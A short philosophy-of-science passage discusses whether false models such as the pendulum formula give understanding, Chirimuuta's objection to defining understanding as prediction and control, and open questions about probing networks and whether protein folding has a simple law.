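Whether false models can give understanding also depends partly on how understanding is defined. The constant-period formula for a pendulum is wrong for every real swing, but a student can correctly learn from it that a longer pendulum swings more slowly. Someone who thinks understanding requires truth can say that the student understands only that relation, while others can say that the student understands the pendulum. Some neuroscientists have gone further and proposed defining understanding as the ability to predict and control. Chirimuuta objects that this would remove the difference between understanding and the ability to predict and control by changing what "understanding" means.

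Other disagreements are about facts. Researchers can use steering to test whether a network relies on a particular physical quantity. As more groups try to turn what they find inside accurate networks into successful new hypotheses, it will become clearer whether this can be done. It is harder to settle whether a system has a short law. Shalyt and colleagues ask this about protein folding, where AlphaFold predicts well but nobody has a simple formula. Finding such a formula would answer the question, but a failed search could mean either that none exists or that people have looked in the wrong place.
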